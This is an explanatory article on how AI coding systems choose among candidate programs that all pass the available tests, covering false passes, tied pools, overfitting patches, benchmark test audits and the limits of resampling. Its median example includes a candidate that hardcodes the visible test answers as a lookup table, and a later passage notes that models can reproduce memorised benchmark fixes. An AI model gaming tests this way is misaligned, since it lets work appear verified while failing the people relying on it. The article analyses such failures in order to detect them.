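# Choosing among AI outputs that all pass the available tests

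## What does it mean for every candidate to pass?

AI systems that write programs often produce several attempts at the same task, run whatever checks they have, and submit one attempt. If several attempts pass every check, the system must still choose among them, and some may contain errors the checks missed, because the checks are rarely complete. Software engineers encountered this problem with automatic bug-repair tools before it arose with language models. Most of the evidence on it comes from code, because people can find out afterwards whether the choice was right by running more tests or reading the program.

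### Drawing candidates and checking them

A *candidate* is one of several complete outputs for the same task, such as a program, an answer, or a patch (a change to an existing program). A *verifier* is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, such as a test suite, a type checker (which looks for mismatched kinds of data in a program without running it), or a second model acting as judge. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) distinguishes generation, which determines the available solutions, from verification, which determines which of them the system returns.

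The simplest way to combine them is *best-of-n*. The system draws n candidates, scores each one and submits the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines the rule so that ties for the highest score are broken uniformly at random. Other systems break ties by order of arrival. For example, the programming rule in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the candidate that passes the most public examples and chooses the earliest if there is a tie. If the draws are independent and come from the same prompt, the earliest tied candidate is on average exactly as good as a random one, so both rules give the same baseline.

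In *search*, the verifier's scores also guide the generation of new candidates. An early example is GenProg, a repair tool for C programs. As *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes, GenProg starts with a population of random patches and runs the tests on each. It then randomly selects patches to keep, favoring those that pass more tests, and recombines and mutates them to make the next population. It stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out. A search that stops at its first success chooses a patch without comparing it to others that pass, and a second run with a different random seed may end at a different passing patch.

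A test for a program usually pairs an input with the output the program should give. *Visible tests* are tests that a system may run while producing or choosing candidates. *Hidden tests* are withheld by the experimenters and used only to grade the final choice. A system can sometimes run a visible test without seeing what it contains. For example, the students whose homework Smith and colleagues used as data learned how many of the instructor's tests their code passed, but nothing about what the tests were. A *false pass* is a wrong candidate that the available verifiers accept.

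Verifiers differ in how many false passes they let through. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) lays them out on a scale, from a rule that accepts every candidate, through artificial verifiers tuned to reject about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of wrong programs, up to a benchmark's public and private tests combined. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a verifier by two rates: the probability τ that it accepts a correct candidate and the probability f that it accepts a wrong one. If a share p of all draws is correct, the share of false passes among the accepted candidates follows from these by Bayes' rule:

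$$\frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,\tau + (1-p)\,f}$$

Passing the same tests is much weaker evidence that a program is correct when the model rarely solves the task. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct program and one in five wrong ones. If the model gets a task right half the time, one in six accepted candidates is wrong. If it gets a task right one time in ten, about 64 per cent of accepted candidates are wrong. (These numbers are invented; the next section gives measured rates.)

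Missing inputs are the usual reason for a false pass, but a test can also use the right input and check too little of the result. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found such tests, which they call weak proxies, in the infrastructure around several repair tools. The tests checked the patched program's exit code but not its output. They passed any program that ended with exit code 0, which conventionally means that it finished without an error.

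### The median example

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, taking the mean of the two middle values when the count is even. The visible tests are that [3, 1, 2] gives 2, [5] gives 5, and [7, 7, 9] gives 7. A model produces four candidates:

```python
def A(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2

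def B(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]

def C(xs):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (5,): 5, (7, 7, 9): 7}
    return answers[tuple(xs)]

def D(xs):
    ordered = sorted(xs)
    n = len(ordered)
    return ordered[n // 2]
```

A is correct. B and D sort the list and return the element at position n//2 (half the list's length, rounded down, counting from zero). That element is the median when the length is odd, but the larger of the two middle values when it is even. C is a lookup table of the three test inputs. All four candidates pass the three visible tests, B and D because every list in them has an odd length.

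| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] (visible) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [5] (visible) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| [7, 7, 9] (visible) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| [4, 1, 9] | 4 | 4 | error | 4 |
| [1, 2, 2, 9] | 2 | 2 | error | 2 |
| [1, 2, 3, 10] | 2.5 | 3 | error | 3 |

A *distinguishing input* for two candidates that pass the same tests is an input on which they give different outputs. Almost any new list distinguishes C from the others. A list distinguishes A from B only if it has an even count and its two middle values differ. [1, 2, 3, 10] does this, but [1, 2, 2, 9] does not, because both middle values are 2. No input distinguishes B from D. Someone has to check the request to learn that 2.5 is the correct answer for [1, 2, 3, 10] and 3 is wrong, because the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right.

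Hidden tests have the same weakness as visible ones, though one hopes to a lesser degree. If the hidden tests for this task included no list like [1, 2, 3, 10], B would count as correct, because "correct" in an experiment means that a candidate satisfied the graders. Wahi points out that true quality is an idealisation, which experimenters approximate with independent tests or expert review, and asks studies to state what their independent evaluation measures.

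### Saturation and the tied pool

With three tests, a score that counts passes can take only four values, so we should expect ties. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) reports the same problem in causal reasoning, where its symbolic score has seven possible values and candidates often share the maximum. *Verifier saturation* occurs when the leading candidates all receive the verifier's top score, so it can no longer rank them. The *tied pool* is the set of candidates for one task that share the best score. Candidates can also tie below the top score. If the best candidates pass only two of the three tests, and the tests are sound, all of them are wrong and none is a good choice.

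"Saturation" also has other meanings in the literature. In *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), it occurs during training when all of a model's attempts at a prompt earn the same high reward, so comparing them teaches the model little. *IBIB* (2026) applies the word to test suites that no longer distinguish the best systems from one another. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) calls a pool near-saturated when a majority vote already reaches the observed ceiling. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), saturation is the plateau that voting approaches as one adds more judgments of the same solution. From here on, "verifier saturation" has only the sense defined above.

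A tied pool can be all correct, all wrong or mixed. If the model had produced A and three other correct programs, any choice would succeed. If it had produced only B, C and D, the system could succeed only by drawing again or repairing a candidate. The pool of A, B, C and D is a *mixed pool*, one that contains both correct and wrong candidates. The choice changes the result only in mixed pools. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* describes a selector as inert when its top-scoring candidates do not differ in correctness. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares selection rules only on mixed prompts, since every rule scores the same on the rest. However, its "mixed" refers to all the samples for a prompt, not only those that tie for the best score. A pool can be mixed in that wider sense even if the tests reject every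 wrong candidate, in which case the choice among the remaining candidates does not affect correctness.

A *tie-breaker* is a secondary signal for choosing within a tied pool. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) uses one in a two-stage pipeline. A fast filter, such as compilation or the first few tests, removes obvious failures, and a learned model then ranks the survivors. How much a tie-breaker can gain depends on the mix of pools. Let a be the share of tasks whose tied pool is all correct and m the share whose tied pool is mixed. A rule that picks a correct candidate in a fraction s of the mixed pools succeeds on a + ms of the tasks. For random choice, s equals r, the average share of correct candidates in the mixed pools. A *perfect selector*, a hypothetical rule that finds a correct candidate whenever the pool has one, has s = 1. The most a tie-breaker can add to random choice is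 therefore m(1 − r).

In the median example, random choice succeeds one time in four and a perfect selector succeeds every time. Over many tasks, the gap between them can be much smaller. For example, if 70 of 100 tasks have all-correct pools, 20 have all-wrong pools and 10 have mixed pools that are half correct on average, random choice gets 75 right and a perfect selector gets 80. Perfect selection would therefore avoid only five of the 25 errors that random choice makes.

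These shares also depend on the verifier. Adding [4, 1, 9] to the visible tests removes C and raises the chance that a random choice is correct from one in four to one in three. Adding [1, 2, 3, 10] leaves only A. Yang and colleagues use a related measure for whole candidate sets. Their success rate is the probability that at least one candidate is correct (coverage) times the probability of submitting a correct one when one exists (conversion). That product credits a selection rule for wrong candidates that the tests had already eliminated, so a tie-breaker alone has to be judged within the tied pool.

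### Three causes of hidden failure

B, C and D are all false passes, but they can have different origins. Suppose B is an honest mistake in which the model tried to write the whole function but overlooked the even case, which no test covered. C is code written to satisfy the tests. Suppose D comes from a misreading of the request. Python's `statistics.median_high` returns the larger of the two middle values for an even count, and a model that took "median" in that sense would write exactly D.

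*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) sorts faulty programs into ten categories. Three correspond roughly to these causes, though the categories describe bugs in general and not only those that tests miss. The first is the missing corner case. Asked for a function that checks whether a host is the local machine, Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, compared the host with three standard names and addresses but left out the machine's own hostname. The second is misinterpretation. A model was asked to convert a number into a string using a given alphabet, but it returned the single letter at that position in the alphabet. The third, prompt-biased code, is the category closest to C. A request about polygons with any number of vertices gave an example with four, and Codex wrote code that works only for four.

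B and D behave identically on every input and, apart from names, are nearly the same text, so the cause of a failure is not always visible in the program. The cause still matters for choosing because it affects how often the same error will recur. A slip may happen in one draw and not in the next, but a misreading of an ambiguous request will probably turn up in many draws, since they all start from the same request.

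C is the easiest of the three to catch by reading the code. *R2V Agent* (2026) includes a verifier that lowers a program's score for hardcoded lookup tables, functions that return a fixed value, and code that suppresses error messages. Such a rule would reject C but not B or D. A program like C doesn't always show an intention to cheat, though. As Wahi points out, an optimiser need not understand the defect in its scorer. For example, a search that mutates code at random and keeps whatever passes will keep a lookup table if it produces one.

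### The vocabulary of program repair

*ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the current terms in automated program repair. A patch that passes the original test suite is *plausible*. A plausible patch is *correct* if it behaves the same way as the developer's intended fix, and *overfitting* if it doesn't. A plausible patch is therefore a passing candidate, and an overfitting patch is a false pass. If the median candidates were patches, all four would be plausible, but only A would be correct, and B, C and D would be overfitting.

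*Overfitting to tests* means satisfying the visible tests without implementing the behaviour they were meant to sample. The word "overfitting" comes from machine learning, where a model can fit its training data closely but do badly on new data. Here, the term covers both the accidental mistake in B and the lookup table in C.

Papers define these terms slightly differently. Qi and colleagues call a patch plausible only if it produces correct outputs for all inputs in the suite, so a patch that produces a wrong output but satisfies a weak proxy check passes the suite without being plausible. Smith and colleagues say a patch overfits when it passes the tests used to build it but fails at least one held-out test. By that standard, B overfits only if the held-out tests include an even-length list on which it fails, whereas by the definition in *ComPass* it overfits regardless of which tests are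 held out.

A person often also has to judge whether a patch is equivalent to the developer's fix. *T5APR* (2023) accepts a plausible patch as correct if it is identical to the developer's or to a publicly reviewed correct patch from an earlier tool. One author checked the remaining patches for semantic equivalence and consulted a second author in doubtful cases.

Smith and colleagues describe a real case that also involves medians. A student's C function for the median of three integers failed one of six automatically generated tests, and GenProg, run with different random seeds, produced different patches that pass all six. One returns 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, while the other is correct for every triple of integers, so together they form a mixed pool. The correct patch keeps the student's equality checks, which return a value as soon as two of the inputs match. Smith and colleagues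 fault it for this, but the checks are harmless because when two of three numbers are equal, their common value is the median.

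## How often is a passing candidate wrong?

The gain from better selection depends on how the wrong candidates are spread across tasks, as well as on their share of all passing candidates. Suppose a system keeps three candidates for each of 100 tasks. All 300 pass every visible test, but 30 are wrong, so the false-pass share is 10 per cent. Those 30 might be all the candidates for ten tasks on which the model misread the request, and every selection rule would then fail on those ten. If they instead came from 30 different tasks, random choice would fail on about ten tasks and a perfect selector on none.

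### The limit on a tie-breaker's gain

The limit m(1 − r) from the previous section can also be written pool by pool. Let N be the number of tied pools and $w_i$ the share of wrong candidates in pool i, which is also the probability that random choice fails there. Since only mixed pools count, the most a perfect selector can gain is the wrong share within each mixed pool, summed over the mixed pools and divided by the number of all pools:

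$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{mixed}} w_i$$

If $\bar{w}$ is the average wrong share over all pools and b is the share of pools that are all wrong, the same quantity is

$$G = \bar{w} - b$$

The second form is useful because many studies produce one candidate per task and report only how often a passing candidate is wrong. We can't tell from that rate how many pools would be mixed, but G cannot exceed $\bar{w}$, so the rate is a rough upper limit on the gain. If 11 per cent of passing candidates are wrong, no tie-breaker can beat random choice by more than about 11 percentage points on tasks of that kind. The possible gain is smaller if the errors cluster, with some tasks producing only wrong candidates.

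### A direct count of tied pools

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues counted tied pools directly as part of SELF-POT, a benchmark that measures how much models gain from extra computation when answering. The programming part has 100 tasks from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site: 30 easy, 28 medium and 42 hard. Five low-cost models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5) each made three attempts at every task. That should have given 500 pools, but only 498 had usable records.

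The visible tests were the public examples in each problem statement. Candidates tied for the highest public score in 465 of the 498 pools, which is unsurprising because the models could run their programs on these examples while working. Yang and colleagues used the hidden grades to sort these pools, once counting every candidate and once counting only those tied for the top score.

| Candidates counted in the 465 pools | All correct | All wrong | Mixed |
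|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate | 358 | 26 | 81 |
| Only those tied for the top score | 426 | 26 | 13 |

The public examples removed every wrong candidate from 68 of the 81 pools that contained both correct and wrong candidates, so the choice among tied candidates mattered in only 13. In some of the 26 pools with only wrong candidates, the best ones may have failed a public example. In the other 439 pools, the tied candidates must have passed every public example, because every program that was correct on the hidden tests also passed its public examples.

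Choosing the earliest tied candidate gave a correct program in 9 of the 13 mixed pools and in 435 of the 465 tied pools overall. Of the 30 failures, 26 were in pools with no correct candidate. A perfect selector would have fixed the other four, raising the number of correct selections across all 500 scheduled pools from 453 to 457. Two of those four failures were from MiniMax M2.5, one from Qwen3-Next and one from GLM-5.

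Yang and colleagues don't report how often random choice would have failed, but the pool sizes give a range. Each mixed pool has at most three candidates, so one-third, one-half or two-thirds of them are wrong. Random choice would therefore fail on between 4.3 and 8.7 of the 13 mixed pools on average, so G is between 0.9 and 1.9 per cent of the tied pools. The earliest-candidate rule failed on four, slightly below the range for random choice, probably by luck in so small a sample.

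They also tested whether a model acting as judge could break the ties. Each model had already read its own three candidates and named the best. If one candidate had the highest public score, the combined rule submitted it. If several tied, the rule submitted the judge's choice if it was among them, and otherwise the earliest of them. This gave 452 correct submissions, against 453 without the judge. The two rules can differ in correctness only in mixed pools, so the combined rule must have chosen correctly in eight of the 13 with the judge, compared with nine without it. Ties were so common that the rule almost always needed the judge, which raised the cost per task for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 3.9 to 7.7 cents.

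This is weak evidence against judges in general, because a perfect judge could have added only four correct submissions. The judge also saw the whole pool, without a list of public scores or any indication of which candidates were tied. A prompt that asked it to compare only the tied candidates might work better. Letting the judge choose from the full pool every time gave just 376 correct submissions, mostly because the process often returned no usable choice. The judge picked a wrong candidate in only 17 of the 81 pools where it lost a correct one.

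I would not generalise far from the 13 mixed pools, partly because of the kind of task. Contest problems are short and self-contained. They state the input and output formats exactly and come with worked examples, so a program that handles the examples is usually right. A request to change a large program rarely comes with such a clear specification. On SpecBench, a benchmark described in the next section, the gap between visible and hidden test results grows with the length of the task. The contest problems were also easy for some of the models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of the 100 with a single attempt, which left a selector nothing to improve.

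G also depends on the number of candidates, since more draws might have added a correct candidate to some of the 26 all-wrong pools and made them mixed. For the same tasks and tests, though, more draws could raise G only to the average wrong share, which from these counts is between 6.5 and 7.5 per cent.

### Hidden failures in security code

Passing the visible tests is weaker evidence of correctness when they leave out whole kinds of behaviour. EvalPlus, an early example from ordinary code generation, added tests to existing coding benchmarks. It showed that weak test suites can accept incorrect programs and even rank models in the wrong order, according to *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026).

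Liang and colleagues studied programs that have to do their job and resist attack. They used five models, four from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek, and 31 Python tasks from three security benchmarks. Each model made five attempts at each of its tasks under several conditions. The researchers split the tests by type of behaviour or attack, so a hidden test might use a different encoding or a more deeply nested input than any visible one. A program counted as correct only if it passed both the functional and the security tests.

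Four conditions ran on all three benchmarks, with 465 attempts in each.

| What the model received | Attempts that passed all visible tests | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement only | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| The requirement and all visible tests | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |
| The requirement, then the raw output of failed tests | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |
| The requirement, then a structured report of failed tests | 360 | 50 (13.9%) |

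In one case, a program for validating web addresses passed every visible check but failed hidden checks that used deeply nested subdomains, user information before the host name, and encoded delimiters.

Showing the tests in advance still helped overall, raising the number of programs that passed both the visible and the hidden tests from 201 to 316. But passing the visible tests became weaker evidence that a program was correct, since nearly one in five programs that passed them failed the hidden tests.

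The two feedback conditions started from the same programs as the requirement-only condition and revised only those that failed a visible test, so the same 213 programs passed at the first attempt in all three. Of these, 5.6 per cent failed the hidden tests. With raw feedback, another 147 programs passed the visible tests after one or two revisions, and 37 of those, or 25 per cent, failed the hidden tests. A system that records which candidates needed repair could use that as a warning sign. However, the revised programs come disproportionately from tasks that were hard for the model, so these counts don't show that repair itself caused the extra failures. They also don't show whether the difference would hold between two candidates for the same task, as it would have to for repair history to work as a tie-breaker.

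The percentages depend on how the researchers divided the tests. A random split would have put similar inputs on both sides and probably given lower rates. Thirty-one tasks is also a small sample, however many times the models attempt them, and Liang and colleagues present the pooled counts as a diagnosis, not a significance test. They did not build tied pools, so their study gives only an upper bound on G.

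### Hidden failures in patches to real software

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes from a GitHub issue and has a human-written fix that the project accepted. A system reads the issue and writes a patch without seeing the tests that the benchmark then runs on it. Most studies of coding agents use these tests as their hidden tests, so wrong patches that pass inflate reported scores and distort any comparison of selection rules that relies on the tests.

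In *Are “Solved Issues” in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that three tools had produced and SWE-bench had accepted. One weakness was that the benchmark ran only the test files that the human fix had changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8 per cent) failed at least one functional test that the human fix passed.

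To look for errors that even the full test suite misses, they built a tool called PatchDiff, which searches for inputs on which a generated patch and the human fix behave differently. It runs the project's tests to trace which functions lead to the changed code. It then gives a language model both patches and asks for a test of one of those functions that passes under one patch and fails under the other. If the test doesn't distinguish the patches, the model gets up to two chances to repair it. PatchDiff runs each successful test 20 times on both versions and keeps it only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once.

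PatchDiff found different behaviour in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6 per cent). These patches aren't necessarily wrong, because an issue often leaves details open and two patches can differ on inputs for which nobody has defined a correct result. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not judge the other 51 from the issue and the project's code.

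One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When an evaluation option was switched off, creating a two-dimensional point raised an error about imaginary coordinates even if all the coordinates were real. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The generated patch skipped that check whenever the option was off, which removed the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. A test that tried to create such a point exposed the difference.

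If the inspected patches are typical, about 74 of the 260 are incorrect. Another 23 failed the full developer tests, but PatchDiff had not flagged them. Adding these gives 97 of 877, the 11.0 per cent that Wang and colleagues estimate. Counting incorrect patches as passes inflated the tools' scores by about six percentage points. The estimate counts none of the 51 unsettled patches as wrong. If all of them were, the same calculation would give about 31 per cent, so the rate is much less certain than "11.0" suggests.

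Running the project's whole test suite would have caught only half of the 22 patches that inspection showed to be wrong. PatchDiff caught the others by comparing each patch with the human fix. A system choosing among its own candidates has no human fix, so it can only compare them with each other, and it still needs some way to decide which behaviour is right.

### Maintainers' reviews of passing patches

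Automated tests also leave out much of what a project wants from a patch. In a review published in March 2026, four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, judged 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). They did not know who or what had written each one. To check their consistency, they also judged 47 of the original human patches, and accepted only 68 per cent of them, although the projects had merged them all years before.

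That figure is a reason not to treat any one reviewer's decision as the truth. Dividing a model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent corrects for this by expressing the rate relative to known good work. Acceptance rates were on average about 35 percentage points below the automated score before this adjustment, and about 24 points below after it. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for noise in the reviews.

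Some of the rejected patches were correct. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches failed to solve the issue or broke other code, which makes them false passes in the sense used here. Others solved the issue but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Both kinds were common enough to affect comparisons between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor but also had more patches rejected for failing at the core task, while the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. The 24-point gap is therefore not a false-pass rate, and we can't use it as one in the formula for G.

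The models also had only one attempt and could not respond to the reviewer as a human contributor would. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so these rates may not describe current systems.

FrontierCode is a more recent benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the grading criteria for tasks from their own code. Some criteria are blockers, which means the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails even one. Such a patch scores zero, and the rest receive a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as style and readability. The graders use ordinary tests, limits on which files a patch may touch, and language models that apply written criteria.

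One of their examples shows how a patch can behave correctly and still fail. The task was to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning but wrote the other lines directly to the error stream. If someone later changes where the function sends its text, the first line will go to the new place and the rest will still go to the error stream. The maintainer had made this flaw a reason to block the patch. No hidden test of current behaviour would catch it, because the patch's output currently matches a correct patch's for every input.

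Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter criteria and larger tasks than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89 per cent more lines on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, with 45.5 per cent, down from 54.6 on version 1.1, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8. In November Anthropic reported 49.1 per cent for its newer Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

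These are average scores, not shares of mergeable patches. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero and no patch can score above 100, so at least 45.5 per cent of Opus 5.5's patches cleared every blocker, and the share may be well above that. The failures also include patches that ordinary tests would have rejected. FrontierCode 2.0 therefore shows that leading models still often fall short of what maintainers would merge, but it doesn't measure how often a patch that passes the visible tests is wrong.

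### Tests that reject correct work

Tests also reject some correct candidates, although everything so far assumes that they don't. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4 per cent of cases. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems on which a strong model struggled. But the faulty problems number about 82, which is 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500.

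The most common fault, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was tests that require one particular implementation. In one problem, the issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which happens to be in the human fix but isn't mentioned in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. Another 18.8 per cent had tests for things that weren't in the description. In one of these, the original fix corrected three separate bugs in a SymPy function, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

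OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents working with a human researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and a separate team of engineers confirmed 249 (34.1 per cent). Some tests were too strict, while others checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named checking too little as the most common problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the agents gave that label to only 4.1 per cent.

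The effect on a system choosing among candidates depends on which tests are too strict. An overly strict visible test removes correct candidates before the choice begins, and may leave only wrong ones in the tied pool. An overly strict hidden test affects the measurement instead. Suppose two patches both make the diagram tool read type hints, but only one defines `get_annotation`. The hidden tests would label that one correct and the other wrong, so the pool would look mixed even though either choice was good. This inflates G and rewards a tie-breaker for picking the patch with the name the tests expect.

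Such guesses could come from memory. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified problems. A model that remembers the fix might be more confident in the candidate that resembles it, and an experimenter could easily mistake that confidence for an ability to detect hidden errors.

FrontierCode checks each task for both kinds of test error before using it. The task's author first submits deliberately wrong or unfinished work to see whether it passes, then submits a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the grader rejects it. For open-ended tasks, Lu and colleagues also use a language model to adapt the tests to a candidate's names and wording, so that a correct patch doesn't fail just because it uses a different function name.

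## Does drawing more candidates help once they pass?

Once a system has a passing candidate, drawing more doesn't make its answer more likely to be correct if it draws each candidate separately from the same prompt and chooses at random among those that pass. The extra draws add correct candidates to the pool, but the system needs a better selection rule to benefit from them. If the system instead revises its candidates in response to test results, further revisions can make passing the tests weaker evidence of correctness than it was at the start.

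### Independent draws on one task

The first section gave the share of false passes among accepted candidates in terms of p, the share of draws that are correct, and τ and f, the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and wrong candidates. For a single task, the chance that an accepted candidate is correct is one minus that share:

$$\frac{p\,\tau}{p\,\tau + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose the verifier accepts every correct candidate and one in ten wrong ones (τ = 1, f = 0.1). An accepted candidate is then correct with probability 0.87 if 40% of all candidates are correct (p = 0.4), but only 0.53 if 10% are (p = 0.1).

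The number of draws, n, does not appear in this formula. Each accepted candidate has the same chance of being correct however many others pass, so picking at random from five accepted candidates is no better than taking the only one that passed.

What n does affect is whether anything passes at all. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* combines the two effects in one formula. Write s = pτ + (1 − p)f for the chance that the verifier accepts a draw. After n draws, random choice among the accepted candidates succeeds with probability

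$$S_n = \frac{p\,\tau}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one candidate passes. It approaches 1 as n grows, so the chance of success rises toward the value given by the first formula but never exceeds it. The numbers below use p = 0.1, τ = 1 and f = 0.1.

| Draws | At least one passes | Random choice is correct | Perfect selector is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
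| 1 | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 57% | 30% | 34% |
| 16 | 97% | 51% | 81% |
| 64 | 100% | 53% | 99.9% |

Increasing the number of draws from 16 to 64 adds two percentage points with random choice and about 18 with a perfect selector. A tie-breaker can therefore help much more in a large pool than in a small one, provided the model gets the task right at least occasionally.

Without a tie-breaker, it is sensible to stop at the first candidate that passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested this on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, by simulating draws from each task's measured rates. Stopping at the first accepted program succeeded about as often as spending the whole budget and cost 5 to 25 per cent less. Moving the savings to tasks that still had no accepted program raised success by 0.56 percentage points on average. The gain is small because none of the models could solve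 most of the problems, and the public tests rarely accepted a wrong program.

### The resampling ceiling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gave the first full statement of this limit. The researchers used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original tests as the verifier and the much larger EvalPlus test suites as the hidden tests. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The researchers used these programs to estimate how often a passing program was correct, which is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited draws and random choice among the passing programs.

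This ceiling rose almost linearly with the model's accuracy on a single attempt. For many of the weaker models, it was below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, so no number of draws would let them match it.

Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90 per cent of the passing programs were correct. In one HumanEval task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also converted each number to an integer passed the original tests because they contained only integers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals.

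Stroebl and colleagues left out 28 MBPP tasks on which every passing program from every model failed the extended tests. They traced most of these failures to a fault in the grader, so the exclusion is reasonable. But it would also remove any task that all the models really did get wrong, so the true ceiling may be slightly lower than they report.

The ceiling applies to a system that submits any program that passes. A weak model's pool may still contain a correct program, so a good enough tie-breaker could exceed the ceiling.

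*Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a later paper that uses the same HumanEval data, reports that stronger models' wrong programs pass more often. Across 17 models, f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rose from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the work above, but the ceiling depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong, which can be lower for a stronger model. Suppose a weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and has an f of 1.5 per cent. About 12 per cent of its passing programs are wrong. For a strong model that is right 87 per cent of the time and has an f of 31 per cent, the figure is about 4 per cent, because it writes far fewer wrong programs. Since f varies so much between models, it is worth measuring again when the model changes, even if the tests stay the same.

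### Why accuracy can fall as draws increase

Most systems face many tasks and submit an answer only when a candidate passes, so drawing more candidates changes which tasks they answer. Easy tasks usually produce a passing candidate right away. Tasks that produce one only after many draws are mostly hard, and for some of them every candidate that passes is wrong. Extra draws add these tasks to the answered set and lower its average accuracy, even though the chance that a passing candidate is correct stays the same for each task.

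Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, and fit the model to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their fit, 58 per cent of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42 per cent are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, the formula gives the following results for a system that submits the first program that passes.

| Draws allowed | Tasks answered | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Accuracy among answered tasks |
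|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| 5 | 95% | 70% | 25% | 73% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 72% | 28% | 72% |

The number of correct answers still goes up, but the number of wrong ones more than doubles. In this example, the later the first pass comes, the more likely the passing program is to be wrong. It is wrong 16 per cent of the time if the first pass comes on the first attempt, 42 per cent on the second and 58 per cent on the third.

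Whether the extra answers are worth having depends on how much harm a wrong one does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second draw is worthwhile here but the third is not. If it does twice as much harm, the system should draw only once. At ten times the harm, the system should not attempt the tasks at all.

Stroebl and colleagues shuffled their 200 programs per task many times and scored each limit on the number of draws. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. The share of false passes rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, and they could not explain the difference.

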